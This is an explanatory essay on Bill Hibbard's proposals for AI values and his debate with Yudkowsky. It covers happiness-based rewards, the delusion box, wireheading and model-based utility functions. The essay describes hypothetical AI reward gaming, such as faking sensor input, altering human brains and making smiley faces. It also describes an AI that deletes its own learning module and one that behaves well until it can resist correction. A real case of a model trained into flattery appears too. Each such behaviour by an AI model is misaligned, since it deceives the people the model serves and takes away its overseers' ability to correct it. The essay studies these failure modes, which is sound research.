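# Bill Hibbard on AI values, model-based utility functions and ethical AI

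## What Hibbard wanted machines to value, and who should set the rules

Bill Hibbard is an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Since 2001 he has written about what goals designers of artificial intelligence (AI) should give a machine much more intelligent than people so that it is safe for humanity. He first proposed rewarding the machine for human happiness. Other writers attacked the idea, and in 2012 he withdrew it and proposed a mathematical design instead. His political views changed much less. From the start he held that the public must decide what such machines value, because otherwise companies and armies will decide it to suit themselves.

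Hibbard is a visualization scientist. At the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC), he was the principal author of Vis5D, which let scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and watch them change over time, and of VisAD, another open-source system for displaying data. He wrote the column "Super-intelligent Machines" (Hibbard, 2001) for the magazine *Computer Graphics* after a talk on intelligent machines by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proved very popular at a graphics conference. The column condensed a draft of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), which has chapters on neuroscience, public policy and moving human minds into machine brains. On the SSEC page for his Machine Intelligence Project, he asks for "collective, democratic control" of the technology.

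### Agents, rewards and utility

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on and observes. For example, the heating controller in a family house can light the boiler or leave it off, and it observes thermometer readings and presses on a button marked "too cold". Suppose the manufacturer programs it to gain a point for every hour without a press and lose a point for every press. Those points are its reward, and reinforcement learning means learning from such rewards which actions to take. After a few weeks, the controller has learned to light the boiler before the family gets up, without being given a rule to do so.

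A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. For example, a heating controller's utility function might assign 1.0 to a warm house with a small fuel bill, 0.7 to a warm house with a large bill and 0.1 to a cold house. Lighting the boiler at six gives an 80 percent chance of warmth with a small bill and a 20 percent chance of a cold house, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Lighting it at five guarantees warmth with a large bill, which is worth 0.7, so the controller waits until six. On a freezing night, the chance of a cold house if it waits until six rises to 50 percent. The expected utility of waiting then drops to 0.55, so the controller lights the boiler at five.

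Most agents of interest have to look further ahead than one morning. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) writes h for the interaction history, the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and u(h) for its utility. The agent adds up present and expected future utilities, multiplying a utility n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher γ makes the agent more patient. Utility three steps away counts for an eighth as much as the same utility now if γ is 0.5, and about 97 percent as much if γ is 0.99.

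### Laws or learned values

The best-known proposal for making robots safe comes from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, which sets out three laws: a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov spent much of his later fiction on the gaps in these laws. In *The Naked Sun*, as Hibbard recounts, a criminal can split a forbidden act into tasks for several robots, so that no single robot can detect the violation.

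In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard gave a more general reason for distrusting laws. Any body of law contains ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can resolve. If the machines judge their own cases, the laws no longer act as a safeguard, but the complexity of the problems such machines face will overwhelm human judges. He compared laws to expert systems, programs that reason from a fixed list of hand-written rules. Programmers had failed to produce intelligent behavior that way because the world is too complex for any fixed list, and he expected rules for good behavior to fail for the same reason.

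The argument about judges is stronger than the analogy. Hand-written rules may be a poor way to make a system intelligent but still a reasonable way to limit one that became intelligent by other means, just as a speed limiter works on a car however skilled the driver is. The problem arises when the system is cleverer than whoever wrote the rules and has goals that the rules obstruct. In the column, Hibbard pictured such a system as a super-intelligent lawyer searching for loopholes. He proposed choosing the machine's goals so that it would have no reason to look for them.

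In an example from Hibbard's 2014 book, a robot police officer sees a hitman aim at a victim. Asimov's first law forbids the robot either to shoot the hitman or to stand by. Hibbard replaces the law with a table of values for nine outcomes, in which each man ends up dead, wounded or unhurt. The value is 1.0 if both men are unhurt, 0.8 if the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, 0.2 if the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt, and 0 if both die. The robot estimates that the victim will probably escape unhurt if it shoots, and will die with a probability of 0.7 if it does nothing. The expected values are 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so it shoots.

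Numbers like these can represent a very wide range of preferences. Hibbard relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944: if someone's preferences among uncertain prospects meet four conditions (they cover every pair of prospects, never run in a circle, and satisfy two more technical requirements), then some utility function represents them exactly. But the table settles the robot's dilemma only because a person has already decided that a dead hitman and a living victim are worth 0.8. A person still has to make the judgment, but when the robot is designed rather than when it acts. In his early proposal, Hibbard tried to get those numbers from people's reactions, so that no one would have to write them down.

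### Rewarding happiness

In Hibbard's plan, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire this ability into more complex machines as what he called innate emotions, comparable to an animal's hunger or fear of pain. Human happiness reinforces the behavior that led to it, and unhappiness discourages the behavior that caused it. Finally, these machines learn to predict future happiness, as investors' programs learn to predict securities prices, and the predictions also serve as rewards. He thought predicted health and wealth could be added in the same way. Hibbard justified using happiness as the measure by appealing to the democratic principle that people are the best judges of their own interests.

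Hibbard saw that the reward must not be a single number such as average happiness, because an agent can raise an average by getting rid of the people who pull it down. If one person's happiness is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the second person's death raises it to 0.9. His model was a mother's love for her children. She values each of them and puts her effort where it is needed. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI researcher, used a similar comparison in August 2025 when he urged developers to give AI "maternal instincts" toward people.

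A mother's love is hard to program, and a reinforcement learner needs a number to maximize. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) came closer to a formula. He would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, which also protects a minority that the majority would like to oppress, and he would keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible value. In the example above, the second person's death then lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent no longer has a reason to cause it.

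Hibbard also ruled out any values in the machine's own interest. He reasoned that people will not be able to follow such a machine's thoughts, and so could never sort out the effects of a conflict between its interests and theirs. He worried even about affection, because someone who loves a person usually wants that person's company, and a machine with that desire might force itself on people. He therefore suggested rewarding the machine only when people want to be with it. He accepted that humans would be responsible for the machines' happiness, since the machines could not safely pursue it themselves.

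A machine that serves people better when it predicts better will learn to improve its own predictions, and so will still develop some self-interest. In 2002 Hibbard called such derived interests safe because they stay subordinate to human interests. But by 2008 he had noticed that a machine might take resources from people to predict more accurately, so he added the condition that it may increase its computing power only when it expects a net gain in the happiness of others.

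### Why a world model should favor the long term

Hibbard thought a machine that collects smiles would look beyond the quickest smile. His reasoning draws on a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning, the temporal credit assignment problem. A reward often arrives long after the behavior that earned it, with many other actions in between, and the learner has to work out which of them deserves the credit. Neuroscientists had identified a mechanism in animal brains that solves this problem when the delay is short and predictable. Hibbard proposed that consciousness extends the same mechanism to harder cases. A mind with a model of the world can simulate events that are not happening, as a chess player does with a line of moves, and in the simulation cause and reward are close together even if months would separate them in life.

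A super-intelligent machine would therefore weigh immediate gratification against lasting happiness roughly as people do for themselves. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, part of an email discussion in May 2003, Hibbard (2003) expected the machine's model to connect happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He wrote that a baby begins by loving its mother for warmth and milk, and that those simple values grow into a rich attachment as the baby learns about her.

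The argument supports a weaker conclusion than Hibbard drew from it. An agent uses a world model to predict which actions lead to which rewards, and the discount rate sets how much distant rewards count. In 2008 Hibbard called for a rate that strongly favors the long term, and for a reward based on life satisfaction over the years rather than short euphoria. But neither the model nor the discount rate changes what the agent counts as happiness. If that measure is badly chosen, an agent with excellent foresight will pursue it more effectively.

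None of this seemed urgent in 2001, when Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years and Hibbard allowed about 100. Hibbard expected one such mind, or a handful, to run on internet servers, talk with billions of people at once and understand their dealings with one another in a single thought, whereas a person can know about 200 people well. In 2026, more than a billion people use AI systems, some of which have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the conversations run separately, and nothing yet resembles a single mind that takes in all of society at once.

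### Who should set the rules

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) described the column as mainly political. It responded to an April 2000 *Wired* article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy advocated a ban on intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard shared Joy's alarm and also Joy's doubt that a ban could succeed, since voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. But he thought voters would accept regulation of what the machines value, as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

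Hibbard himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison with cars a year later. Movements for product safety begin after products have hurt people, but a movement to regulate super-intelligent machines would have to begin before the machines hurt anyone, because they could dominate the debate over their own regulation. He expected companies to want machines that maximize profit and armies to want machines that win wars. He did want a ban on using the machines as weapons, modeled on the ban on biological weapons, but he would have let the military use benevolent machines for medical care and humanitarian work.

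His fullest defense of regulation came in the 2003 email discussion, where his main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a private organization working on AI safety. In an earlier post to *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) responded to the charge that officials would not understand the designs. He said that designers would have to show that they were safe, and that the Manhattan Project had clever government employees. He argued that outlaw projects would not overtake law-abiding ones because they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a federal project could draw on vastly larger resources. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and offered little beyond the hope that democracies would develop AI first.

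Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a runaway growth of intelligence. He conceded that regulation would be too late if the change came too fast for governments to react. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0, giving reasons but no calculation.

Yudkowsky replied that democracy does not make anyone infallible and that Congress cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the SIAI. This is a weak answer to Yudkowsky's point about competence, but it shows that their real disagreement was over who has the right to make such a decision for everyone else.

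In 2008 Hibbard restated the policy as a new social contract, under which a mind may have much more than normal human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He gave another reason to ban intelligent weapons: a small group could use them to rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

That fear of a small group became central to his politics. In a dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, he said he worried less about a machine that fails to learn human values than about one that learns its wealthy owners' values perfectly and dominates everyone else for their benefit (Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*). Muehlhauser suggested slowing the technology down, for instance by persuading leading researchers of the danger. Hibbard thought pressure from business, medicine and the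 military made that impossible, and wanted a public movement like those for civil rights and arms control. Muehlhauser doubted the public could judge such matters wisely, and was just as worried about well-meaning builders who overlook side effects. When pressed on why he feared the technical problem less, Hibbard said it was intuition and that he had no proof of a solution. Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) likewise identifies the greatest danger as the use of AI as a tool of military and economic competition, which gives a machine motives against some people from the outset.

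The tenth chapter of the 2014 book works this out. Once money can buy intelligence, and intelligence makes money, the gap between minds will widen quickly. The most intelligent will discuss the future in languages that ordinary people lack the neurons to learn. Hibbard thought the likeliest result was a comfortable dependence, in which the cleverest minds provide for the rest out of compassion. He shows with one formula how ownership could enter a machine's goal:

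u = Σ c(d) · u_d

Here u_d is the value that person d gives to an outcome, c(d) is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A public system would give everyone equal weight. A company could set the weights by shareholding, and a would-be emperor could take all the weight.

Hibbard preferred a machine that serves everyone's values, but he admitted that it would have to observe everyone closely enough to predict them, which he called intrusive and at odds with his somewhat libertarian instincts. He considered letting people opt out, but those who withdrew entirely would have no direct influence on the machine and would depend on the compassion of others. Private machines for separate groups would avoid having one system that observes everyone, but they would compete, with unpredictable results. He called the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma" and did not resolve it.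 He had also grown less hopeful about weapons, expecting legal debate to slow the development of robot soldiers but probably not stop it.

Hibbard did insist that developers have a duty to humanity. He argued that because their decisions will affect everyone, law and public opinion should treat them as humanity's agents, just as a lawyer is a client's agent. The usual protection against a corrupt agent is transparency. His own forecast implies that transparency will offer less protection over time, because publishing a design helps only those who can still understand it. In 2003 he had suggested that safe machines could check each other's designs, which assumes that people got the first ones right.

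In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) commented on a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had noted some three hundred efforts to write ethical principles for AI. Hibbard suspected that one aim of these efforts was to replace mandatory standards with voluntary ones. He wanted mandatory standards, above all a requirement that developers disclose how their systems work and what they use them for.

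## The dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky over rewarding happiness

In three rounds of email between 2002 and 2006, Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness. Most of the argument took place on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a moderated "topic focus" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. The two men disagreed about how a machine built to Hibbard's plan could go wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.

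### A machine that protects its goals

In December 2002 Yudkowsky objected that a simple goal system running on reinforcement would break down once it could modify itself. Reinforcement changes such a system's goals, but the system judges every action by its current goals. Suppose a household robot has learned from a family's smiles to value making pancakes, and engineers then let it edit its own program. It predicts that the children will tire of pancakes next year and that its reinforcement module will then teach it to value something else. That would lead to fewer pancakes, which is worse by the robot's current goal, so it deletes the module and keeps making pancakes.

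Hibbard (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, replied that Yudkowsky was probably picturing a crude learner, and that a robust one would have a world model from which planning would emerge. Later that day Yudkowsky (2002), in a message of the same title, wrote that he had assumed such a model and did not see how it helped. In the pancake example the model causes the harm, because a robot that could not foresee next year would have no reason to delete anything. Yudkowsky thought people avoid this problem because they treat a moral argument as a claim about something outside themselves, on which they may be mistaken, so they can accept a change of goal as a correction.

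This objection applies to Hibbard's design if rewards change the machine's goals, as they do in the robot. But Hibbard seems to have meant a machine with one permanent goal, human happiness, that learns only how to achieve it. That machine would keep its ability to learn, because learning helps it achieve that goal.

It would also resist any change to the goal itself, so Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover from "philosophical errors by the programmers" if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. His best guess was that good consists of people getting what they want, however they define it, but he added that he might be wrong about that too. He also doubted that reinforcement alone could produce a moral sense. He thought human altruism came from particular evolutionary pressures on ancestors who argued about one another's motives. An AI has no such ancestors, so its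 designers would have to transfer the moral complexity directly.

### Drugs and mannequins

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, drafted one. The rule covered any artifact that learns and can perform at least a set number of operations per second (he guessed 10¹⁵). Such a machine could have only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness. Experts in human behavior would train the algorithm that recognized happiness.

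Yudkowsky answered that a euphoria drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. If he was right, testing could not show whether a machine was safe, because a dangerous one would behave like a safe one until it was strong enough to win.

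Hibbard (2003), in his reply the next day, returned to his argument that a mind with a world model would look past immediate signals to family, freedom and health. He offered himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also objected that Yudkowsky's argument would defeat any definition of values based on things a machine can observe. The SIAI's own guidelines avoided this, he wrote, only by leaving their value words undefined, which gave unscrupulous designers a loophole.

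The example shows that a mind can start from simple signals and come to care about a person, but Hibbard had no evidence for his further claim that this would happen in any truly intelligent AI. He rejects the doll because he loves his wife, not just the sound of her voice. A machine that gets its reward from the sound, and correctly predicts that a recording will produce it, has no such reason to refuse.

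### Tanks and smiley faces

The longest round of the dispute began in June 2006, on SL4 and three other lists, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on two chapters he was writing for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One chapter quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure and followed it with a story about the US Army. In Yudkowsky's fullest telling, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly sorts 100 new photographs, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

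The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, in which the network picks up on the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. It traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research that had guarded against this mistake. In a similar anecdote, a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but the researchers trained it badly on purpose. Learning systems do sometimes pick up the wrong feature, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on that being possible, but the legend isn't evidence of how often it happens.

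In the chapter, Yudkowsky then asked whether an AI hard-wired to value smiles would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that he had never proposed a network like the army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a super-intelligent machine, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

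Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers* that "the AI *is* the code", so the machine pursues whatever its learned classifier accepts as a smile. He said Hibbard was imagining a machine that reads its code, sees what the programmers meant and hands the code back if it is wrong. He also argued that training would not catch the mistake. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers cannot mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for little against so many smiling objects.

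Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. In his message of June 12, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that he meant friendliness, and said that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Suppose a machine is trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. It later encounters two more human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that accepts all five new pictures both fit the fifteen training examples perfectly. The machine can easily distinguish a smiley from a face, but it cannot determine from the new pictures which rule the trainers had in mind.

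This answers the charge of contradiction, at least for the 2001 plan. In that plan, a simple recognizer supplies the reward for a much more capable machine. The machine may understand that a smiley is not a person, but its reward still comes from the recognizer. Hibbard himself defended reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, which implies that improving the means does not improve the motives.

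A more accurate recognizer helps less than one might expect, because a powerful machine searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a recognizer wrongly accepts only one kind of object in a million. It will look faultless on ordinary photographs, but a machine that can design ten million kinds of object will find about ten that pass, and it needs only one that is easy to make.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as a prediction. He showed that the examples don't determine where the boundary lies, but not that a learner will draw it around smileys. That depends on which rules the learner finds first, and he had little evidence about that. He also had no working alternative. He wrote that he could think of hardly any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*, his own earlier design, that he would still call correct.

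### Recognition that keeps learning

Hibbard had already changed his plan in a 2004 conference paper. In his message of June 7, 2006, he repudiated hard-wired recognition. He kept reinforcement learning, which he thought was critical to intelligence, and kept collective long-term human happiness as the basic value.

The 2004 design has two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognizes it. Hibbard's main reason for this design was that people might change, perhaps by taking on other physical forms, and the machine should still recognize them as people. The design also partly answers Yudkowsky's question of 2002, since people can keep correcting the machine when they disagree with what it recognizes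 as happiness.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the plan if he could not give a general proof. In this version, the machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how. It models what gives each person lasting happiness and how their interactions affect it. It combines everyone's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to change the number of people. It also gives unhappiness extra weight and counts the dead at the lowest possible value, as in Hibbard's other writings. Yudkowsky called all this rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The comment was harsh, since the conditions do remove real dangers, such as the incentive to kill unhappy people. But none of them limits what the machine may do to people to make them satisfied.

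Yudkowsky thought the relearning design had the same flaw as the old one, because a machine rewarded for agreement instead of smiles could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In his last message of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree on how to classify things, especially on what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn that consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans.

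The reply is circular, because the machine's current idea of a human decides whose agreement counts. Suppose it serves a village of 100 people, and its recognizer mistakes 150 talking dolls for people. The dolls then help train the recognizer, and when the machine asks whether dolls are people, they outvote the villagers 150 to 100. Under the 2001 plan a mistake stayed as it was, but here it can help confirm itself. The machine would not need dolls if it could pressure or persuade real people into agreeing.

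Hibbard did not claim to have removed every danger. He thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so a designer could do little more than make it "more likely". He added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a super-intelligent machine from his 2001 paper.

### The error Hibbard admitted

Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. This objection came closer than the smiley-face example to the fault that Hibbard eventually conceded. Hibbard (2006) answered on June 8 that the goal was long-term life satisfaction, which people recognize in those who are active, loved and doing meaningful work. Powell replied that the machine could then switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

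Hibbard asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that people express their emotions partly through what they say, so the machine would take their words into account. That protects people before the operation, but afterwards they would say they were satisfied, and the machine would count that too.

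In 2008 Yudkowsky called the mistake he saw in Hibbard's plan the fallacy of magical categories, which means trusting a simple word to capture everything its user wants from it. What counts as a smile depends on a person's purpose. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone choosing a goal for a powerful machine would not want a painted smile to count. Yudkowsky added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

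Hibbard defended machine learning of values again in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. He compared values to language, where programs that learned statistically from real speech and writing did better than the rules linguists had spent generations writing down, and he expected the same of human values. Muehlhauser granted that a super-intelligent machine could learn human values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the worst possible value, so a range of imperfect methods for combining people's values would still avoid it. Muehlhauser answered that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that a machine could avoid extinction while leaving everyone drugged and attached to feeding tubes.

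In September 2012 Hibbard admitted in print that the machine he had described in 2001, 2004 and 2008 would maximize its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. His later work calls this corrupting the reward generator. For example, a machine might give a lonely man lasting satisfaction by helping him make friends, which takes years and may fail, or by altering his brain so that he is content alone. If the second method is quicker and more certain, the machine will choose it. Hibbard credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, in a 2005 book, and Daniel Dewey, in a 2011 paper.

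Hibbard also wrote that the smiley-face argument was "now moot", which was true of it as a criticism of a plan he had given up. But Yudkowsky had described much the same error years earlier with the example of the drug, as had Powell with the example of pleasure centers, and Hibbard's note mentions neither example. The question about classifiers also applies beyond that plan, since any machine that learns its goal from examples may learn the wrong boundary.

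### What language models add

Since 2022, large language models have provided new evidence in the dispute. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and they handle words like "happiness" much as people do. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that nobody has to define happiness in code any longer, because the model has already learned the word from its use. Training on examples or on written principles then steers the model toward chosen values. In one early result, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times larger. The essay calls the problem tractable but not solved, since users can trick models into acting against their values and the models sometimes fail without being tricked.

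That supports Hibbard's comparison with language more than his 2001 plan, which began with the narrow skill of recognizing happiness. Language models acquire broad understanding first, and developers train their behavior afterwards. This also counts against part of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He said the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which has turned out to be much easier than he suggested, at least for familiar cases.

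Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it pursue them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky's institute never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. He asks only whether the good behavior of the language model GPT-4 shows that specifying those values is easier than the institute had thought.

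Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the worry about motives a newer form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the system is powerful. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that this concern has "real force" but presents it as less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

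A small case from 2025 shows that rewards can teach a model to flatter users even if it understands what flattery is. On April 25 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

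The company's checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the users approved of it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This is very close to Hibbard's goal of long-term life satisfaction, and it does not solve the problem he admitted in 2012, since a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies its users.

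OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release, in time to restore the earlier version. It could do this because the model had no way to stop it, whereas the machine in Yudkowsky's 2003 scenario behaves well until it is able to prevent such a correction.

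## Defining a goal so that the agent does not deceive itself

A machine that gets its reward through sensors can raise that reward by tampering with the sensors instead of changing the world around it. The heating controller that loses a point whenever someone presses "too cold" could disconnect the button and collect a point every hour in a freezing house. Hibbard calls this self-delusion, meaning that an agent alters its observations to get high utility whatever the real state of the world. It is also called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent current into the reward centers of their brains. In later experiments, rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation.

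### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the problem a mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box is any device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. With each action, the agent can send the box a program, which the box runs on whatever the world sends back. A reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so a program that always outputs a reward of 1 gives it the maximum reward whatever happens in the world.

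Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it earns honestly. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), because the agent earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth more once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.77 if r is 0.7. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so any agent whose average honest reward is less than 1 will end up using the box.

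This applies even to AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined and proved optimal, though no computer can run it exactly. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its utility is the reward it observes, so it chooses the box. GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes an agent that takes over its own reward signal.

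Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't learn from rewards. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations will fake them. An agent that tries to predict its observations will program the box to produce predictable ones, and so stop observing the world. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, since it learns more from the world than from its own program for the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard disagreed, because people want machines to do many things besides learn. In his 2014 book he added that a knowledge seeker is prone to unintended instrumental actions, meaning harmful actions it takes only because they help it reach its assigned goal.

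### Computing utility from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy in how he thought about his own dogs. He could not see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based that judgment on a mental model built from past observations. A film on television would not change it, because he knew films are make-believe. He proposed that an agent's utility function should likewise be based on a model built from its past observations.

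The agent first follows a temporary utility function that rewards learning. It can decide when to end this period by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In a complicated world it should keep learning afterwards, perhaps in alternating periods.

Next it chooses an environment model, the program that best explains its interaction history h. Each candidate program q gets a score:

score(q) = P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

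The first factor is the probability that q would produce the agent's observations, given its actions. The second is the prior, which halves with every extra bit in the program's length |q|. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. The first factor is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives 0.125, so if it is one bit shorter, its doubled prior gives it the larger product. But if the observations continue in the same proportions, the first program's better fit outweighs its extra bit after 90 observations.

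The agent then matches the designers' specification to something in its model. The designers write the specification before the agent has learned the model, so they describe what they care about instead of referring directly to parts of the model. For example, they might set utility at 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and supply his name, address, photographs and recordings so that the agent can identify him.

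Finally, the agent computes utility from the model's hidden states, which it cannot observe directly:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states, and the formula averages the utility of all such sequences, weighted by their probability. If Smith has a 0.9 chance of being healthy given the agent's latest information, utility is 0.9. Suppose the agent now shows its own camera a recording of Smith jogging. The history h includes the agent's actions, and the model has learned that the picture after this action contains no information about Smith. The probability stays at 0.9, so the agent gains nothing from showing the recording.

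If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent may fail, or it may keep exploring to find a match. A specification can also match several things. Hibbard accepted that his method therefore needs some prior knowledge of the environment and cannot work in an arbitrary one. He thought designers would know enough about the physical world, and left the matching algorithms to research on recognizing people and objects.

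In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard granted that the agent needs an accurate model, but argued that a bad model causes simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head. But even when a model predicts the world very well, the specification can pick out the wrong part of it. Yudkowsky's question about smiley faces therefore still applies, because an agent with no reason to fake a picture of a happy person may still have a reason to build a real object that fits the description of one.

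The second step also has a practical problem. Hibbard acknowledged that no known algorithm finds the best program. Limiting the length of the candidate programs makes the search finite, but he said that even the approximate methods available in 2012 needed too much computing power for real-world agents.

### Betting on a lamp

Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples and said he had no proof for any broad class of agents. In the second example, the main variable can be pictured as a lamp. The lamp stays on or off for four steps, and then a random draw with equal chances sets it for the next four. At each step the agent bets on the lamp's state one step later, earning 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The agent sees the lamp through a camera, but it can also switch on a delusion box and choose what the camera shows.

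During training the agent fakes the picture for a step or two and then stops. The picture always returns to what it showed before, so something other than the picture must store the lamp's state. The agent's model therefore contains both the lamp and the picture, and the specification matches the lamp.

An honest agent knows the lamp's state and how long ago the last draw was, so three of every four bets are certain to be right, and the fourth depends on a new draw. Its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the box on can only guess, and averages 0.5. If the agent instead earned its points for matching the picture, it could use the box to make the picture agree with every bet, and would average 1.0, compared with 0.875 for an honest agent.

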